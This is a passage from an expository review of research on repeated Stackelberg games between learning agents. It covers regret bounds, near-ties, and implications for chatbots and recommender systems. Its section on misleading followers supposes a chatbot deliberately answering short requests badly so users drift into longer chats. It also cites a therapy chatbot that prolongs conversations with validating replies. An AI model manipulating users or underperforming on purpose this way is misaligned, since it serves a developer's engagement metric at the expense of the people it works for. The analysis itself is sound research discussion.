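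Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, call this alignment assumption restrictive and replace it in some cases. Their leader looks for a "stable" policy, where every alternative to the follower's best response is either clearly worse for the follower or nearly as good for the leader. They show how to find nearly optimal stable policies for contracts that pay the follower a fixed share of the proceeds, and for persuasion problems with only two states. They also give a game where this is impossible, and their general result still assumes alignment. In game X, a2 is stable and a1 is not, so a leader who insists on stability gives up 0.1 per round.

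The condition on L\* is stricter in one respect, because it applies to all pairs of outcomes, not just nearly optimal ones. But Theorem 5.1 bounds both players' regret, while Camara and colleagues and Collina and colleagues bound only the leader's. The bounds can't be compared directly because Donahue and colleagues study a different setting, in which rewards are random with fixed averages. They suggest that the idea of stable actions might help relax their condition.

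### Excusing a player's own mistakes

The other way to reach √T is to lower the benchmarks further. The self-γ-tolerant benchmark for player i allows for the player's own errors as well as the other's:

β_i = the lowest value, over all ε from 0 to γ, of [ min over a in A_ε and b in B_ε(a) of v_i(a,b) ] + ε

For a given ε, the follower's allowed errors reduce its own utility by at most ε. The leader's benchmark can fall much further, because A_ε includes any action that could turn out well, even if another nearly optimal response would make it turn out badly.

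Donahue and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that a pair of algorithms achieves regret of order √(A·B·T·log T) for both players. The algorithms require the weakly decentralized version of the game, in which the leader sees the follower's responses. The follower runs ActiveArmElimination, and the leader runs PhasedUCB, which uses the observed responses to infer which ones the follower has not yet eliminated. PhasedUCB then scores each action as if the follower will choose the remaining response that is best for the leader. This optimism is acceptable because the benchmark allows for any choice within A_ε.

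A lower bound of order √((A − 1)·B·T) shows that this rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses games in which both players have identical utilities and may have to find one good pair of actions among many. In these games, L\* is 1 and the benchmarks equal the equilibrium utilities, so LipschitzUCB cannot improve on √T either.

The faster rate is a poor guide to how much the leader earns. In game P with δ = 0.01, the leader's benchmark falls from 0.51 to 0.01 because a1 followed by b2 now counts as an excusable outcome. Over a million rounds, the leader's benchmark total is 10,000, compared with 510,000 under the γ-tolerant benchmark. The paper's text gives the new value as 0.2 + δ, which is correct for games X and Y but not for game P.

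## What do the results tell us about AI systems that learn alongside people?

Donahue and colleagues end their paper with brief advice for designers of systems in which two agents learn together. They suggest encouraging followers whose errors shrink steadily and leaders who wait before drawing conclusions. They also suggest letting people express preferences in more detail, so that near-ties are rarer. They do not spell out what this means for their two examples, but it could look like this:

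| Advice | Chatbot (the user leads) | Recommender (the system leads) |
|---|---|---|
| The follower's errors shrink | The chatbot tries out response styles early on, then settles | Previews and reviews help the user choose better over time |
| The leader waits | The user tries a way of prompting several times before giving up on it | The system gives little weight to a new user's first choices |
| People express graded preferences | The user can explain how good an answer was | The user rates items on a scale instead of with a thumb up or down |

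### What the advice involves

A chatbot developer controls the follower and can decide how long it experiments. If the chatbot keeps trying random styles in 5% of its responses, it never stops making errors, so the guarantees in the main theorems don't apply, though the loss may still be small.

A recommender's developer controls the leader, which loses reward by waiting. A system that followed the ExploreThenUCB algorithm exactly would first show every slate equally often, including the bad ones, and then discard the results. In the model, the user cannot quit during this phase, but a real user could cancel the subscription.

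Yu and Chen independently give another reason for the leader to be cautious. They prove that the leader's regret can be linear when both players run the standard UCB algorithm. One of their remedies is for the leader to pick a random action in a small share of rounds, about 1% if there are a million rounds. The follower then keeps practicing with every action, and the leader does not have to delete any data. A recommender could do this by occasionally showing a random slate. But they prove that this works for a fixed game with clear gaps between the best and next-best actions, which is easier than the worst case that Donahue and colleagues consider.

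The argument for graded preferences depends on the Lipschitz constant L\*, the largest ratio between the two players' utility differences. Suppose two films are worth 0.9 and 0.6 to a user, who gives both a thumbs up. A system that counts thumbs gets a utility of 1 from each film, so its utility difference is zero while the user's is 0.3, and L\* is infinite. If the user rates the films 9 and 6 out of 10 and the system maximizes ratings, the difference is 0.3 for both the user and the system, and the ratio for this pair is 1.

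A finer rating scale does not help if the user really is almost indifferent between the two films. If the films are worth 0.60 and 0.61 to the user but one earns the service much more money, the ratio stays large however carefully the user rates them. The impossibility result depends on near-ties like this.

### How well the assumptions fit

The model assumes that each player's utilities stay fixed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives an example in which utilities stay fixed only briefly. A listener wants calm music while working, although songs by a favorite singer would hold their attention longer. When relaxing later, the same listener wants to hear the singer. Shirali treats the listener in these two situations as two types of user and assumes that interests are fixed only within a session. Fixed utilities are therefore more plausible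 for one chat session than for a streaming profile that someone uses for years.

Shirali's model also gives reason to doubt that the user's errors will shrink. A deliberate process in the model determines whether the user starts listening, and an impulsive one determines how long they continue. The impulsive process does not improve with practice, so a user may keep spending time in ways they do not value. The model is theoretical and does not test how real listeners change.

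A more basic problem is the number of rounds needed for a useful guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Donahue and colleagues' main regret bound limits the loss per round to (A·B/T)^(1/3), where A and B are the numbers of leader and follower actions and T is the number of rounds. With ten ways of prompting and ten response styles, this limit falls to 0.1 only after 100,000 rounds, or almost 14 years for someone who sends 20 prompts a day. Real users may learn much faster, because the bound covers the worst case and assumes very noisy rewards, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

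Recommenders have far more actions than this. A service that shows five of 100 films can choose among about 75 million slates, and ExploreThenUCB would have to try each of them many times. A practical system has to assume that similar slates will get similar responses. Donahue and colleagues suggest future research on linear utility functions, which would be one way to build in this assumption.

Not knowing the horizon is also a problem. If ExploreThenUCB is set up for a million rounds and the user leaves after 10,000, it may have spent all of them exploring. A common fix for bandit algorithms is to start with a short horizon and restart with one twice as long each time it runs out, but the paper's theorems do not cover this.

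The follower algorithms learn separately about each leader action, whereas a chatbot that learns from one prompt that its user likes short answers will probably apply this to other prompts. The main theorem allows this, since it only requires the follower's errors to become small after each leader action. Applying what it learns across prompts can reduce the chatbot's errors sooner, but it can also mislead the chatbot if the user wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice.

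### Followers who mislead the leader

Donahue and colleagues leave out strategic choices of algorithm, arguing that in many real interactions people and systems learn from experience without optimizing how they learn. Shirali, however, cites two earlier groups of researchers who found empirical evidence that users act strategically toward recommendation algorithms.

Yu and Chen turn their example of a follower who misleads the leader into a general method for followers who know the leader's rewards:

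1. The follower picks the pair of actions that gives it the highest utility.
2. It plans to play its part of that pair whenever the leader chooses the matching action, and to answer every other action with the response that is worst for the leader.
3. It checks whether the leader would then prefer the matching action. If not, it rules out this pair and tries the next best one.

In the long run, this never leaves the follower worse off than at equilibrium, because the equilibrium pair always passes the check. Yu and Chen simulated a game with five actions per player and randomly drawn average rewards. Manipulation raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when it knew both players' rewards. In a separate experiment, where the follower had to learn them from noisy observations, the gain was about 0.3.

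Donahue and colleagues' theorem does not protect a leader who faces such a follower, because the follower's deliberate errors never shrink. In Yu and Chen's original example, the leader ends up with 0.2 per round, below even its γ-tolerant benchmark of at least 0.25.

If a developer profits from long conversations, its chatbot could in principle learn to answer short, direct requests badly so that the user drifts toward longer chats. A chatbot that can tell how satisfied its user is has some of the information it would need to do this. Shirali describes a related conflict of interest, in which a therapy chatbot prolongs a conversation with validating replies while delaying real progress.

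Users can also steer an algorithm. Suppose the singer's songs keep Shirali's listener on the platform for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. If the listener accepts every suggestion, a system that maximizes listening time will recommend the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the system, the listener has to turn down the singer more than two times out of three, and gives up some enjoyment each time.

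Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up with what the algorithm prefers. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as another click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. This supports the advice to give people more ways to express their preferences, although in Shirali's model the user leads and the algorithm already knows how to respond.

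### Leaders who mislead the follower

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a leader who sets a trap for a follower that runs UCB. They use this game, in which the leader's utility comes first:

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader wants to play a2 while the follower plays b1, but the follower does better with b2 when the leader plays a2. So the leader first plays a1 for about 1,000 rounds, in which b1 gives the follower a reward of 1 each round, and then switches to a2. The follower in this model sees only its own actions and rewards, and its average reward from b1 is still high after the switch, so in the simulation it kept playing b1 for about 3,500 more rounds. The leader received a reward of 1 in each of them.

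Kocabay and colleagues prove that such a leader beats its Stackelberg value if it gains more in total during the trap than it loses during the bait. Their example does not meet this condition. The leader in their model can commit to a random mixture, and playing a1 with probability 1/11 makes the follower indifferent between its responses. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, the leader gets about 0.91 per round, which is its Stackelberg value. Relative to that value, the leader loses about 910 in total during the bait and gains only about 320 during the trap.

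They nevertheless report a gain of about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds, because they compare the deceptive leader, who earned about 150,000, with an honest one who earned only about 95,000. The honest leader played exactly the mixture that makes the follower indifferent, so the follower chose b1 only about half the time. If the honest leader had played a1 in 12% of rounds instead of 9%, b1 would have been clearly better for the follower, and the leader could have earned about 175,000. The simulation shows that a leader can manipulate a UCB follower's records, but not that deception was the leader's best option.

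Their other simulations also gave mixed results. In random games with ten actions per player, the deceptive leader earned about 2,100 over 20,000 rounds, while the honest leader earned 9,900. In the game above, a follower that checked for sudden drops in its rewards escaped the trap after three rounds.

The followers that Donahue and colleagues describe would not fall into this trap, because they see what the leader does and keep a separate record for each action. They would learn nothing about b1 after a2 from a thousand good experiences with b1 after a1. People and chatbots that generalize lose some of this protection. If a streaming service fills a row called "Top picks" with excellent films for a month and then with sponsored ones, a user who has learned to trust the row may keep choosing from it.

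Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews which learning rules resist manipulation by a leader. A leader can push its payoff above the Stackelberg value against many common algorithms that favor the action with the best average payoff over all past rounds, but it has no lasting advantage against algorithms with vanishing "swap regret". With these algorithms, the follower could not have done much better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action.

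Near-ties can make this protection take effect very slowly. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader gets 1 if the follower plays Left after Up and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 0.01 for playing Right after Up and 0 otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but if the follower's swap regret is still 0.005 per round, the leader can get as much as 0.5. The follower's tiny error has a large effect on the leader, as in the games behind Donahue and colleagues' impossibility result, but here the leader benefits.

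### Leaders who settle for a local optimum

In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) cite Donahue and colleagues for the claim that the Stackelberg value cannot be approximated when the learner is noisy. The theorem they cite is narrower, because it rules out satisfying both players at once but does not rule out satisfying the leader alone.

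Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider only the leader's utility. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's, and both choose at the same time. The leader can randomize among its actions, and the follower responds nearly optimally to the leader's average play across all past rounds. Earlier research had shown that the number of rounds needed to find the leader's best strategy in such a setting can grow exponentially with the number of actions available to the follower. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore aim for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, where no small change to the leader's action probabilities would raise its utility by much.

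Under some technical conditions on the payoffs, their algorithm finds an approximate local equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions. The number of rounds still grows exponentially with the accuracy required, and they prove that this is unavoidable.

Learning can be slow because the follower has a long memory. A leader that has played one action for 1,000 rounds needs another 1,000 rounds of a different action to bring its average to an even split between the two. After 100,000 rounds, it needs another 100,000. In the games Donahue and coauthors use for the lower bound, the leader has to move its average along a path of length about 1/ε to get within ε of a local equilibrium. Each step takes longer than the one before, so the whole path takes at least e^(C/ε) rounds for some positive constant C.

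A chatbot that gave equal weight to everything in its history with a user would have a similar problem. The longer the history, the longer the chatbot would take to adjust when the user changed their approach. Giving less weight to old data would speed up the adjustment and make the follower harder to trap with old rewards, but its estimates would be noisier.

### When a misaligned algorithm helps

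In Donahue and colleagues' negative results, differences between the players' utilities lead to losses during learning. Such differences can be useful in a later paper that Donahue co-wrote, *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025). That paper studies an algorithm that shortlists options for a person who sometimes misjudges their own preferences.

In their example, Alice chooses among three routes, and only the best one, x1, has any value to her. She ranks the routes correctly 90% of the time and otherwise puts x2 ahead of x1, so on her own she picks x1 with probability 0.9. An algorithm that shared her true ranking would shortlist x1 and x2, leaving her just as likely to make a mistake. An algorithm that ranked x3 above x2 would shortlist x1 and x3, and Alice would then always pick x1 because she never puts x3 ahead of it.

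The algorithm helps because it agrees with Alice about the best route and disagrees only about the others. Song and colleagues prove that if only one option has value to the person, the best algorithm puts that option first and the others in reverse order. An algorithm that swaps the person's favorite with a worse option always does more harm than one that does not. Under a standard model of noisy rankings, disagreement also hurts when the person is very inaccurate or when the swapped options are both near the top of the person's list.

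These results are compatible with the 2024 paper because the setting and the measure differ. Song and colleagues model a single choice in which Alice's error rate is fixed, and they count only the human's welfare. Donahue and colleagues model repeated choices by two learners and count both players' regret. If Alice made the same trip every day and learned from each one, she would eventually stop confusing x1 with x2, and the misaligned shortlist would lose its advantage.

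An algorithm often has many users, and a shortlist that helps most of them can hurt the rest. If 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have the opposite, the algorithm that maximizes total welfare favors the majority and can leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. Song and colleagues show that adding a little randomness to the shortlist can sometimes make every group better off than it would be without the algorithm. The shortlist then occasionally includes an option the minority likes, which they are likely to choose and most other users will correctly ignore.
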